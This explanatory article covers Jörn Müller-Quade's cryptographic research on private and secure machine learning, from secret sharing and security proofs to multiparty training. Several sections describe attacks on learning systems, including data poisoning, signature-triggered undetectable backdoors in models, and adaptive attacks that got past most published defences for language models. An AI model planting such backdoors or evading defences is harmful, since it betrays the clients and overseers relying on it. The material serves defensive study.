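# Jörn Müller-Quade on cryptography for private and secure machine learning

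## Who Müller-Quade is and how secure computation works

Jörn Müller-Quade is a cryptographer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), where he has held the chair of cryptography and security since 2009. In 2010 he also became a director at the FZI, a Karlsruhe research centre that brings university computer science into industry. FZI had 25 directors in 2022, all of them professors who supervise its research groups. KIT's faculty portrait credits him with initiating the security centre KASTEL in 2011. It was one of three cybersecurity centres that the federal research ministry launched that March, according to *KASTEL*, a profile by ZKM, the Karlsruhe arts centre where his group has exhibited. In October 2026 he was head of KIT's cryptography group and spokesperson of the KASTEL Security Research Labs, according to KIT's *Welcome to the Cryptography and Security Group*. Since 2018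 he has also led a working group at Plattform Lernende Systeme, the national AI platform that the research ministry founded in 2017. The platform's 2025 progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, lists him as joint head of the sub-group on IT security and privacy, with Detlef Houdeau of the chip maker Infineon. It also still lists him as an FZI director.

He came to the field from mathematics, with a 1998 doctorate in computer algebra. After a postdoctoral stay in Tokyo, he ran the Karlsruhe part of a national project on quantum cryptography, and from 2003 to 2008 he led a junior research group on cryptography meant to stay secure over the long term. The Federal Constitutional Court heard him as an expert on voting machines in 2008. He and his group won the German IT Security Prize for two fairly practical inventions, the voting scheme Bingo Voting in 2008 and the software protection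 method Blurry Box in 2014. Blurry Box is a patented technology of Wibu-Systems, which has since appointed him to its supervisory board. Most of his research on private computation is joint work with doctoral students and colleagues, and some of the ideas are theirs.

In medicine, the problem behind that research is that a diagnostic model needs many patients' records, but the records are held by different hospitals and the law may forbid pooling them. In a release from the press service idw, Müller-Quade called data the Achilles heel of medical AI systems, because nobody benefits without enough data and the data are also where the systems are hard to secure. Secure computation aims to produce the result without pooling the records. Dörre (2025), in *On (not) Trusting Trusted Hardware*, a KIT dissertation with Müller-Quade as first referee, describes two main approaches. One is multiparty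 computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result from their private data while revealing only the result. The other runs the computation inside specially protected hardware.

### Three hospitals add up their cases

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to know how many cases of a rare disease they have treated in total. A has treated 12, B 30 and C 7. None wants to tell the others its figure, and they know of no outsider all three would trust with the figures.

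They can use secret sharing, which means splitting a value into random-looking shares that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits of any sum are kept. Hospital A picks two shares at random between 0 and 99, 45 and 80, and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count, 12. The third share is 87, because 45 + 80 + 87 = 212, which becomes 12. B and C do the same with their own counts. Each hospital keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the others.

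| Count | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 | 45 | 80 | 87 |
| B: 30 | 61 | 22 | 47 |
| C: 7 | 90 | 5 | 12 |
| Column sum, modulo 100 | 96 | 7 | 46 |

Each hospital now adds up the column of shares in its possession and announces the sum. The three announcements are 96, 7 and 46. They add up to 149, which counts as 49, and 12 + 30 + 7 is indeed 49. The trick works because addition does not care about order: summing the columns first and then the row of results gives the same total as summing each hospital's shares first. (The true total must be below 100, or it would wrap around as well. A real system would simply use a much larger modulus.)

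Two shares of a number reveal nothing about it. Someone who has A's first two shares, 45 and 80, can add them to get 25 modulo 100, so the secret is 25 plus the missing share. If the missing share is 87, the secret is 12. If it is 5, the secret is 30, and if it is 75, the secret is 0. Every possible secret from 0 to 99 fits exactly one value of the missing share, and because A chose its random numbers evenly, the pair (45, 80) was equally likely whatever the secret was. Someone who already thought 12 was a likely figure has no reason to think it more or less likely after seeing the pair. More computing power does not help, because the two shares contain no information about the secret.

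Addition is easy with shared numbers. So is multiplication by a publicly known constant, because each hospital can multiply its own share without communicating with the others. To multiply two secret numbers, the hospitals have to exchange further messages. With addition and multiplication they can in principle compute any function, including the training of a machine learning model, though this requires extra computing time and communication.

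### What a security proof consists of

The table shows that the protocol gives the right total, but the claim that it is secure needs a more careful statement. KIT's portrait of the group describes provable security as a mathematical proof that, in a model of reality and under explicit assumptions, nobody can violate clearly defined security goals. Müller-Quade prefers such proofs to defences against known attacks. For the three hospitals, the goal is that no hospital learns anything beyond the total. The attacker, to begin with, is a single curious hospital that sees every message it receives. The assumptions are that the hospitals can send each other shares without anyone listening in, and that their random numbers are truly random.

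"Anything beyond the total" is still slightly imprecise. Hospital A knows its own 12 and learns the total of 49, so it can work out that B and C have 37 cases between them. Cryptographers define what a secure protocol may reveal by imagining a fully trusted helper, called an ideal functionality. Here the helper takes one number from each hospital in private, adds them and tells everyone the sum. A could work out the 37 with such a helper too, so it isn't a breach if the real protocol lets A do the same. Likewise, if B and C pool what they know, they can deduce A's 12 exactly, even with the helper. No protocol for this task can prevent these deductions, because they require only the total and the hospitals' own numbers.

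The proof then compares the real protocol with the ideal one. It must show that a program given only what the helper would have disclosed could have made up everything the attacker sees in the real protocol. This program is called a simulator. For hospital A, the simulator gets A's own count of 12 and the total of 49. It splits the 12 into shares just as A would, say into 45, 80 and 87 again. For the shares that A expects from B and C, it draws two random numbers, perhaps 18 and 54. A's column sum is then 45 + 18 + 54 = 117, which reduces to 17. The simulator draws B's announcement at random, say 70, and sets C's to 62 so that the three announcements give the total of 49.

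None of these invented messages depends on B's 30 or C's 7. Yet they follow exactly the same probabilities as the messages in a genuine run, so A has no way of telling the two apart. Anything A could extract from the real messages it could also have extracted from 12 and 49 alone. In symbols, if *x*, *y* and *z* are the counts of A, B and C, the proof shows that

View_A(*x*, *y*, *z*) ≡ Sim(*x*, *x* + *y* + *z*),

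where the left side is everything A sees, the right side is the simulator's output, and the sign between them means that both have the same probability distribution. Many protocols achieve only a weaker version, in which the two sides differ but no feasible computation can detect the difference.

An ideal functionality may disclose some extra information if its designer decides that this is tolerable, usually for the sake of speed, and writes it into the helper's behaviour. Dörre does this for a protocol that trains decision trees on two parties' data. The proof then holds for the protocol with that leakage, and readers can see in the definition what is leaked.

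The assumptions deserve as close a reading as the goal. The hospitals' private channels would in practice rest on encryption, and most encryption is secure only if some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. Such an assumption can prove weaker than people thought. Around the end of November 2026, the AI company Anthropic presented quantum algorithms, found with unreleased AI models, that are relevant to two recommended encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Müller-Quade, Jager and colleagues (2026), in *Gerüchte um Verschlüsselung*, saw no immediate danger and regarded the existing recommendations as valid for the time being. A security proof shows that a scheme is secure if the underlying problem is hard. A discovery like this leaves the proof valid but changes how confident one should be that the problem is hard.

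### Attackers who follow the protocol and attackers who don't

So far the curious hospital has followed the protocol and only studied the messages afterwards. Cryptographers call such an attacker semi-honest. A malicious attacker may deviate from the protocol in any way, and the hospitals' protocol is not secure against one.

Suppose C waits until A and B have announced 96 and 7. These add up to 103, which counts as 3. C's honest announcement would be 46, so C knows the true total is 49. But it announces 97 instead of 46. The others compute 3 + 97 = 100, which counts as 0, and conclude that none of the three hospitals has ever had a case.

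With the trusted helper, C could still have lied about its own count, since no protocol can stop a participant from doing that. But it would have had to submit its number before learning anything about the total. To arrive at 0, it would have had to guess that A and B have 42 cases between them, whereas in the real protocol it doesn't need to guess. Because the attack has no counterpart in the ideal world, no simulator can reproduce it, and the proof against malicious attackers fails at this point.

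One fix is for each hospital to first commit to its column sum by publishing a sealed version that it cannot change later. The hospitals open the seals only after all three have been published. C can still shift the total by an amount it chooses in advance, which has the same effect as lying about its count. It can also refuse to open its seal after seeing the others' sums. Security definitions often explicitly allow this refusal because it is hard to prevent when most participants may be dishonest.

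A hospital may be honest at the start of a computation and be hacked partway through. In 2021, Müller-Quade and five co-authors published a security notion and a protocol for this situation which, according to KIT, were the first to protect an honest party's secrets even if an attacker takes over that party during the computation. They rely on very simple hardware modules that are assumed to be unhackable, such as switches and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

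### When protocols run together

A security proof for a single run of a protocol can miss problems that arise from the context in which it runs. Suppose the hospitals repeat their count a month later, when A has 15 cases, and A's software saves effort by reusing its first two random numbers, 45 and 80. The third share must now be 90. Hospital C received 87 last month and receives 90 today, so it can tell that A has three more cases, even though each run on its own is as private as before.

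Universal composability (UC) is a security model in which components proved secure remain secure when combined. This requires a stronger proof for each component, showing that the real protocol and the ideal functionality look alike to an environment, a program that represents everything else going on. The environment chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs and can communicate with the attacker while the protocol is running. If no environment can tell the two apart, a designer can build a large system and prove it secure as though the trusted helper existed, then replace the helper with the real protocol, and the system remains secure. This guarantee covers runs that draw fresh randomness each time. Two runs that share their random numbers, like A's, count as a single larger protocol, for which the proof fails.

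UC does not reduce what the outputs reveal. If the hospitals compute the total once with C and once without, the difference is C's count, even when a trusted helper computes both totals.

Proofs in this model usually depend on an outside prerequisite, such as a random string that all parties trust and nobody could have rigged. KIT notes that such prerequisites are often unavailable in practice. With Brandon Broadnax and Jeremias Mechler, Müller-Quade has proposed a notion similar to UC that instead uses timed assumptions, which assume only that an attacker cannot solve a certain problem within a limited time.

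### Four other tools

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting them. The hospitals could encrypt their counts and send them to a computing centre, which would add the encrypted counts and return an encrypted total that only the holder of the secret key can read. Dörre lists homomorphic encryption and secret sharing among the techniques for building MPC protocols.

In federated learning, each data owner trains a shared model on its own machines and sends only the model updates to a server. The server merges the updates, typically by averaging them, and sends the new model out for another round. The data owners may be hospitals. In the version that the machine learning researcher Volker Tresp describes in Plattform Lernende Systeme's report, they are the users of individual devices.

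A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area meant to hide a computation from the machine's operator. The program inside runs at close to normal speed, and the hardware is supposed to block all other software on the machine from accessing its data. Some manufacturers also claim protection against certain physical attacks. In October 2026 Jeremias Mechler gave a live demonstration of AI computations on sensitive medical data inside what KIT calls a "cryptographic enclave", which kept the data hidden.

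Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular program is running on a particular protected system. Before sending patient records to an enclave, a hospital requests this evidence. It sends the records only if the evidence comes from the expected manufacturer's hardware and identifies the program the hospital agreed to.

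## Why he holds that defending against known attacks is not enough

Müller-Quade argues for proofs because attackers adapt to defences. KIT's faculty portrait, written as "we" for his whole group, describes the task of cryptography as protecting systems against an intelligent attacker. Unlike rust or bad weather, such an attacker studies the defence and looks for a way around it. Protecting a system only against known attacks therefore gives short-term security, which lasts until someone finds a new attack.

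*Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit*, a 2019 white paper by Müller-Quade and seven co-authors, gives the example of intrusion detection systems that compare network traffic with a database of patterns from earlier attacks. These systems recognise known attacks quickly but miss unknown ones. Attackers can also buy the same product and test variants in their own laboratory until one gets through. This kind of protection is an empirical defence, which means that the only evidence for it is that the attacks tried so far have failed.

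A proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The proof for the three hospitals' addition rules out every way a curious hospital could learn more from the messages it receives than the total allows, without having to list those ways. This guarantee holds only within the proof's security model.

If an attack succeeds anyway, the group concludes that the model or one of the assumptions was not realistic enough, and can then improve the model or drop the assumption. When hospital A reused its random numbers, for example, the cause of the leak was easy to find because the proof required fresh ones for each run. An empirical defence has no such list of requirements to check. Its designers can block the new attack, but they don't learn how many others remain.

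The proof itself may also be wrong, a third possibility that the portrait leaves out. The encryption method OCB2 had a published security proof from 2004 and became an ISO standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge messages in it, and the cause was a mistake in the proof. Such mistakes are much less likely when a computer checks the proof line by line.

### Three kinds of attack on learning systems

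The 2019 white paper applies some of this thinking to AI. Its eight authors came from three universities, four companies and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), so the position is not his alone. They sort attacks on learning systems into three classes.

Attacks on prediction manipulate the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. The attacker looks for blind spots, where a small change to the input leads to a wrong answer for reasons that people can hardly follow. Researchers call the manipulated input an adversarial example. In 2018, for example, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made an image classifier misread a stop sign by putting a few stickers on it. Researchers at KASTEL (2025) attacked the traffic light recognition of a complete autonomous vehicle under real conditions. Such an attack could make a car run a red light.

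In attacks during learning, also known as poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. A training set can contain millions of examples, and the authors note that in practice it is hard to verify that nobody has altered any of them. The attack may reduce the model's accuracy in general or plant a backdoor. A car with a backdoor in its steering model would drive normally until a particular situation arose, and then steer the wrong way.

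The third class consists of attacks on privacy. An attacker who sends a model well-chosen queries may extract information about the people in its training data or reconstruct the model itself. One cited example is a system for setting drug doses, from which researchers could infer patients' genetic markers.

Against these attacks they propose four lines of research:

- Hardening models against manipulated inputs. People can be fooled by false data too, so the authors' first aim is to catch up with the reliability of human decisions.
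- Testing models on unusual inputs that software generates automatically, and not only on ordinary cases.
- Learning methods that protect personal data, including distributed training in which the owners never exchange their data.
- Explaining a model's decisions, because a black box is a problem for security.

Hardening and testing are mostly empirical. For hardening, the authors cite a paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that is best known for breaking defensive distillation, then one of the most respected defences. This fits the argument of the KIT portrait.

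They also want every AI system to have a technical fallback level, so that the larger system around it keeps operating safely if the AI malfunctions, comes under attack or behaves dangerously of its own accord. They write that the method of provable security "could" also be applied to AI systems, but they give this only one sentence and no example.

Müller-Quade also told Plattform Lernende Systeme, in an interview about certification, that even experts often can't follow how an AI system reaches its decisions, and that a system nobody understands is much harder to certify. In some cases, he said, one would probably have to combine AI with well-understood protection mechanisms. He also said that a single certificate is not enough because a learning system can change, so certification has to become an open process. He called a wrong music recommendation "no drama" and would reserve the effort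 for critical uses such as autonomous driving and medical technology.

In *Patientendaten schützen, Diagnosen verbessern* (2020), a Plattform Lernende Systeme press release about medicine, he called data the Achilles heel of these systems. The release also says, though not in a quote from him, that faulty or deliberately falsified training data can lead to wrong diagnoses, and that patients may then receive the wrong treatment. In the underlying white paper, he and his co-authors recommended certification to ensure, among other things, that nobody has falsified the training data. An independent committee could regularly re-examine certified systems, and there could be a recall process.

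His recent statements add little on whether proofs can work for AI. In an April 2025 editorial, he and the other two members of the KASTEL research programme's executive board wrote that quantifying security "stays clear of heuristics" and allows systematic trade-offs with other requirements. They were referring to projects like 4Crypt, a camera-equipped assembly table that records workers for quality control while protecting their privacy. Its researchers started from a cryptographic proof, then estimated what an attack would cost and how tempted an employer would be to request recordings without good reason. In September 2026 he gave a talk on how quantum computers threaten encryption, according to KASTEL's *Jörn Müller-Quade about quantum computers and cryptography*. Between 2024 and 2026, he does not seem to have publicly addressed whether his argument extends to language models.

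### Backdoors that no test can find

There is strong evidence that empirical defences fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored their attacks to published defences for language models and got past most of them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, goes further with a theorem about a client who pays an outside company to train a model. The company wants to be able to control the model's answers later. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message with a code that anyone can check but nobody else can forge.

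The company adds a hidden check to the model. The check treats the last digits of the input values, which hardly affect what the input looks like, as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company has chosen. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like a model without the check. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the client would have to forge one to notice a difference by testing. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor through tests, however the client chooses them.

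A client who could read the program might spot this check. For certain simple types of neural network, the four authors therefore construct a second kind of backdoor, which stays hidden even from someone who has all the model's weights and its training data. This relies on a further hardness assumption.

The theorem supports Müller-Quade's view that passing tests is weak evidence. It also complicates certification, because an examiner who has only the finished model cannot rule out such a backdoor. Checking the training data does not help either if the company inserts the backdoor afterwards. The examiner would need evidence about the whole training process.

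It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan showed with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa in 2024. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer *f* is a linear function of the input, because then

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for every *r*. A user who suspects that *x* contains a trigger draws a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts. With *r* drawn from a wide enough range, each query looks like a random input, so the trigger has gone. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the difference is wrong at most about 2% of the time, and the user can repeat the procedure and take the most common result.

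This is a proof in Müller-Quade's sense, and it works against backdoors that nobody has detected. But it requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure. The 2024 results cover labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and one other class. Nobody knows of such a structure for photographs of road signs.

### What a proof can promise about a stop sign

The main objection to applying his argument to AI is that nobody can formally define the goal for a task like recognizing road signs. The goal for the three hospitals was easy to write down, because the helper adds three numbers. A car's model should answer "stop" for every image that looks like a stop sign, so its goal would require a formal definition of those images. If engineers had one, they could program it directly and would hardly need machine learning.

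Researchers therefore prove something narrower, namely that the answer stays the same for all images within a certain distance of a given one. This is certified robustness. A widely used method is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the model on each copy and takes the most frequent answer. Suppose the model gives the top answer with probability *p*A and the runner-up with probability *p*B. Then the most frequent answer cannot change within the radius

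*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of standard normal values lie below 1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from working out how much harm a change of size *d* can do. Such a change shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the probability of the top answer drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ), and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *d*/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 can push the top answer down from 90% to about 75%. A change of 0.64 can bring both answers to 50%, where the guarantee ends. These limits hold for every attack within the radius, whatever method the attacker uses, which is the kind of protection Müller-Quade asks for.

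The radius of 0.64 is small, however. Distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally can move each by only 0.0017 before reaching the radius. That is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 colour values by 0.5 produces a distance of √(1,200 × 0.25), or about 17.3. This is some 27 times the radius, so the proof, though still correct, does not cover the sticker.

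A second gap is that the certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is right. If the system already misclassifies the clean sign as a speed limit, smoothing can certify that mistake too.

One can reply, in the spirit of the KIT portrait, that the sticker showed which part of the model was unrealistic and that researchers should improve it, as some have. In 2020, for example, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published certificates against an attacker who can repaint one patch of limited size in any way. That model still doesn't cover several stickers in different places. Repeated improvements may never lead to a complete definition of "looks like a stop sign", whereas the hospitals' goal was complete from the start.

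Cyberagentur, the German government's cybersecurity innovation agency, is also unsure how much formal proofs can achieve. Its research programme *Robust and Secure Machine Learning for Security and Defense-Relevant Systems (RSML)* aims, among other things, to formally verify models. The agency says that formal proofs of how such models behave are missing or insufficient, and that it is uncertain whether the programme can reach its aims at all. According to Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* (2026), the three remaining consortia entered the fourth phase, on securing the training process, in January 2026.

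Proofs are more promising against attacks on privacy, because privacy has formal definitions. One is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the output of a computation.

### When an assumption weakens

Even when the goal is clear, a proof depends on its assumptions, and the quantum algorithms Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 weakened an important one.

They concern learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding the unknowns shared by many linear equations when each equation has a small random error on its right-hand side. Without the errors this would be school algebra, but they seem to make it hard even for quantum computers. The variants Ring-LWE and Module-LWE use equations with a regular algebraic pattern, which makes encryption more efficient. All these problems correspond to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many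 dimensions. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored the algebraic pattern and treated structured lattices as though they were as hard as generic ones.

The new algorithm exploits the pattern. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, its running time is roughly

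*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each structured block, *k* is the number of blocks, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. To see what this means, set poly(*k*) to 1 and use logarithms to base 2. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 then raises the cost from 2^64 to 2^81 steps. For an attack that takes 2^*n* steps, the same doubling raises it from 2^256 to 2^512. Larger blocks therefore add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

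These simplified figures are far from the amount of computation the attack would actually need. The two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by increasing *k*. CIRG estimated that attacking their smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which it called "galactic". Previously known attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible. The group expects improvements soon but cannot tell whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

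Other experts distinguished theory from practice in much the same way. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He stressed in a later addition, reproduced in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of blocks. The effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth.

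This episode supports the claim that people can learn something from a failure when there is a proof. Cryptographers could immediately name the weakened assumption and the systems that rely on it. Schemes built on unstructured lattices do not rely on that assumption, and CIRG saw the rest of Anthropic's results as evidence in favour of those schemes.

But a proof can also make a scheme look safer than it is if readers remember the guarantee and forget the assumption behind it. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had made this complaint on his cr.yp.to blog in June 2026. A well-known 2012 paper offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for Ring-LWE, but its proof assumes that certain problems on ideal lattices, another kind of structured lattice, are hard. Bernstein argued that no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption.

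In the statements he and colleagues gave on 1 December, Müller-Quade saw no immediate danger because the attacks offer an advantage only for very large keys. He added that many further results could follow, and that some of the proposed schemes may not withstand quantum computers. He wants fallbacks based on symmetric cryptography and hash-based signatures, and systems that can quickly switch encryption methods. He also recommends combining several methods, so that an attacker has to break more than one.

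Tibor Jager of the University of Wuppertal saw no new need for action, but Müller-Quade called for work on emergency plans to begin immediately because, with AI, work that used to take years now takes days. An earlier sign of this came in July, when researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). That attack did not affect any system in production either.

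## Training on several owners' data with multiparty computation

Müller-Quade's group worked on private training in "Secure Federated Machine Learning", a project with the software company SAP. The project aimed to train a neural network on several parties' data while keeping each party's data secret from the others. The project's three-year grant also paid for part of the research on the cryptographic enclave, according to KASTEL's *Cryptographic Enclave*.

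MPC can do this in principle, but the overhead is high. Adding shared numbers takes almost no extra work, but training also takes enormous numbers of multiplications and comparisons, which require the parties to exchange messages.

### One multiplication of shared numbers

Suppose hospitals A and B hold shares of two secret numbers, *x* = 6 and *y* = 7, and want shares of the product. A holds *x*₁ and *y*₁, and B holds *x*₂ and *y*₂, where *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. They can't just multiply their own shares, because the product also contains *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁, and each of these terms combines shares that the hospitals must keep secret from each other.

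The usual way out is a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The hospitals hold all three in shared form before they start, and neither knows the values. Say *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 6. Each hospital subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. They then exchange the results, so that both learn *x* − *a* = 4 and *y* − *b* = 4. Writing *e* and *f* for these two differences,

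*xy* = (*a* + *e*)(*b* + *f*) = *c* + *e*·*b* + *f*·*a* + *e*·*f* = 6 + 4·3 + 4·2 + 4·4 = 42.

Both hospitals know *e* and *f*, so the formula only asks them to multiply shared numbers by public ones and add up the results. Each can do that alone with its own shares. Here is one possible set, again modulo 100:

| | A's share | B's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 59 | 43 | 2 |
| *b* | 12 | 91 | 3 |
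| *c* | 70 | 36 | 6 |
| Product *xy* | 70 | 72 | 42 |

A computes 70 + 4·12 + 4·59 + 16 = 370, which reduces to 70. B computes 36 + 4·91 + 4·43 = 572, which reduces to 72. Only one of them adds the 16, or it would count twice. They learn nothing about *x* from the opened 4, because the random *a* hides it. They must use each triple only once, because reusing one would reveal the difference between two secrets, as happened when hospital A reused its random numbers.

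Triples don't depend on anyone's data, so the parties can prepare them beforehand, in the offline phase. Even then, each multiplication usually requires an exchange of data, according to Universität Stuttgart's *Kurzbericht CRYPTECS Verbundprojekt*. The researchers there reduced the amount of data exchanged by using triples made of whole matrices. For example, a network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications for 100 training examples. With a separate triple for each multiplication, the parties would have to open 200 million differences. With one matrix triple, they open only the masked examples and the masked weights, which have 1.1 million entries together. The Stuttgart group measured running times 28% to 74% lower than with the best previous protocols. Similar triples for image models made the online phase of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 40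 times faster than with a 2018 protocol.

In *Leveraging Multi-Party Computation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, a KIT dissertation with Müller-Quade as first referee, Jiang (2026) stores fractions as scaled whole numbers, which adds a step to multiplication. With a scale of 100, for instance, 1.5 and 2.5 become 150 and 250. Their product is 37,500, but 3.75 should be stored as 375, so the parties also have to divide the shared result by 100.

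### Comparisons and waiting times

Neural networks compare numbers very often. The most common activation function, ReLU, computes max(*x*, 0), which replaces every negative number with zero, and a network may apply it millions of times when processing a single image. Without encryption, this is among the fastest operations a processor can do.

Comparing numbers takes a lot of work when they are split into shares, because neither party can tell from its share whether the secret is negative. Suppose the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If A's share is 81, then B's share of 25 makes the secret 6, and a share of 75 makes it 56, which stands for −44. To find the sign, the parties have to add their shares digit by digit without revealing the digits. In binary, the first digit of the sum depends on a carry from the second, which may depend on a carry from the third, and so on. Each carry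 requires multiplying secret bits, and many of these multiplications can't start until others have finished. One comparison of 64-bit numbers therefore takes dozens of small multiplications and several rounds of messages.

Jiang moves much of this work into the preparation phase by using function secret sharing, in which the parties hold shares of the comparison function itself. This makes the online phase faster, but the scheme relies on a trusted dealer to distribute the prepared material, and MPC is meant to remove the need for a trusted outsider.

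The number of communication rounds can affect running time more than the amount of computation. In his 2025 dissertation, Dörre reports that a general MPC protocol by Hamada and colleagues took 43.61 seconds to train a decision tree on 8,192 records. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per message, which is realistic between distant sites, it took 4,821.56 seconds, or about 80 minutes. The difference corresponds to about 95,000 consecutive delays, which a faster processor would not shorten.

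Large language models are harder still. In 2025 Wen-jie Lu and colleagues presented BumbleBee, a system that lets one party use another's model without either revealing its secrets. It took minutes to generate a single token (a word or part of a word) with a seven-billion-parameter model. Training a model takes far more computation than using one.

### The 2023 white paper and Sadeghi's objection

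Müller-Quade, Houdeau and seven others assessed these methods in the October 2023 white paper *Datenschatz für KI nutzen, Datenschutz mit KI wahren*. They considered homomorphic encryption hardly practicable for training deep neural networks because it requires so much computation. They found that MPC protects privacy but can require a lot of communication, which makes it impractical in many applications too, although some newer approaches seemed likely to be more efficient.

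They were more favourable to confidential computing, the industry's name for processing data inside secure enclaves. It needs less communication than MPC and increases confidence considerably if the hardware manufacturer is trustworthy, a condition that MPC doesn't need.

The paper rates federated learning best for scalability, provided that nobody can infer personal data from the model updates. That is a demanding condition. If a hospital updates a linear model using a single patient's record, for example, the update is just a multiple of that patient's values. The paper acknowledges such inference attacks and also warns that participants could poison the model. It concludes that combining federated learning with differential privacy has worked best so far, and suggests running the combination inside enclaves to protect the exchange of updates. KASTEL is more critical. In its description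 of SECAIMED, a joint project with the German Cancer Research Center, it warns that hacking even one participating institution can have devastating consequences and that legal questions remain unresolved.

The white paper deals mainly with legal questions. Müller-Quade and Houdeau rated the legal status of homomorphic encryption, MPC and confidential computing as unclear, so a company can pay for these protections and still not know whether it complies with data protection law. They called for the law to recognise such methods. Under their proposal, independent bodies would set standards and certify techniques for making data anonymous, much as authorities approve cars, and the law would then presume that a company using a certified technique had made its data anonymous. They also proposed an exception in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for uses in the public interest, under strict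 security measures and access controls.

Such a certificate would need a precisely defined scope, because a proof for an MPC protocol shows that the computation reveals nothing beyond its result, but the result itself may still identify someone.

One of the co-authors, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, heads the System Security Lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt and has himself worked on computing with encrypted data. In an undated interview, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi*, he said that purely cryptographic solutions do not yet scale, especially to huge models with billions of parameters, and pointed to better algorithms and to hardware as the alternatives under study. His objection still seems right, because Thomas Schneider, also in Darmstadt and a specialist in this kind of MPC, named scalability and performance among the open challenges in a June 2026 keynote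 (Schneider, in *Private Machine Learning via Multi-Party Computation*).

### A decision tree in three messages

One response is to give up some secrecy for speed. Robin Berger, Felix Dörre and Alexander Koch did this for decision trees in a 2024 paper, which became the third chapter of Dörre's dissertation. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions such as "is the blood pressure above 140?". To find good thresholds, a training program needs only the order of the patients' values, not the values themselves, and the labels, such as who had a heart attack. Berger, Dörre and Koch therefore chose an encryption method that makes comparisons easy.

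In order-revealing encryption, anyone who has two ciphertexts made with the same key can tell which of the hidden numbers is larger. The scheme encrypts a number bit by bit. For each position, it derives a random-looking value from the key and all the preceding bits, and doubles the value if the bit is 1. For example, 12 and 14 are 1100 and 1110 in binary, so the first two entries of their ciphertexts are identical. The third entries start from the same value because the preceding bits agree, but 14 has a 1 there, so its entry is twice the entry for 12, which shows that 14 is larger. The fourth entries are unrelated.

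The scheme also lets someone add a second key to a ciphertext without decrypting it, and remove the first key afterwards. Two hospitals, A and B, use this as follows:

1. B encrypts its patients' values with its own keys and sends them to A.
2. A adds its keys to B's ciphertexts and returns them, together with A's own encrypted values and its labels.
3. B removes its own keys. All values are now under A's keys, which B doesn't know. B trains the tree on the ciphertexts and sends it to A, who decrypts the thresholds.

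B sees A's labels unencrypted. It also learns the order of all values for each attribute and, for each pair of values, the first bit in which they differ. The security proof explicitly allows this leakage and assumes that both hospitals follow the protocol.

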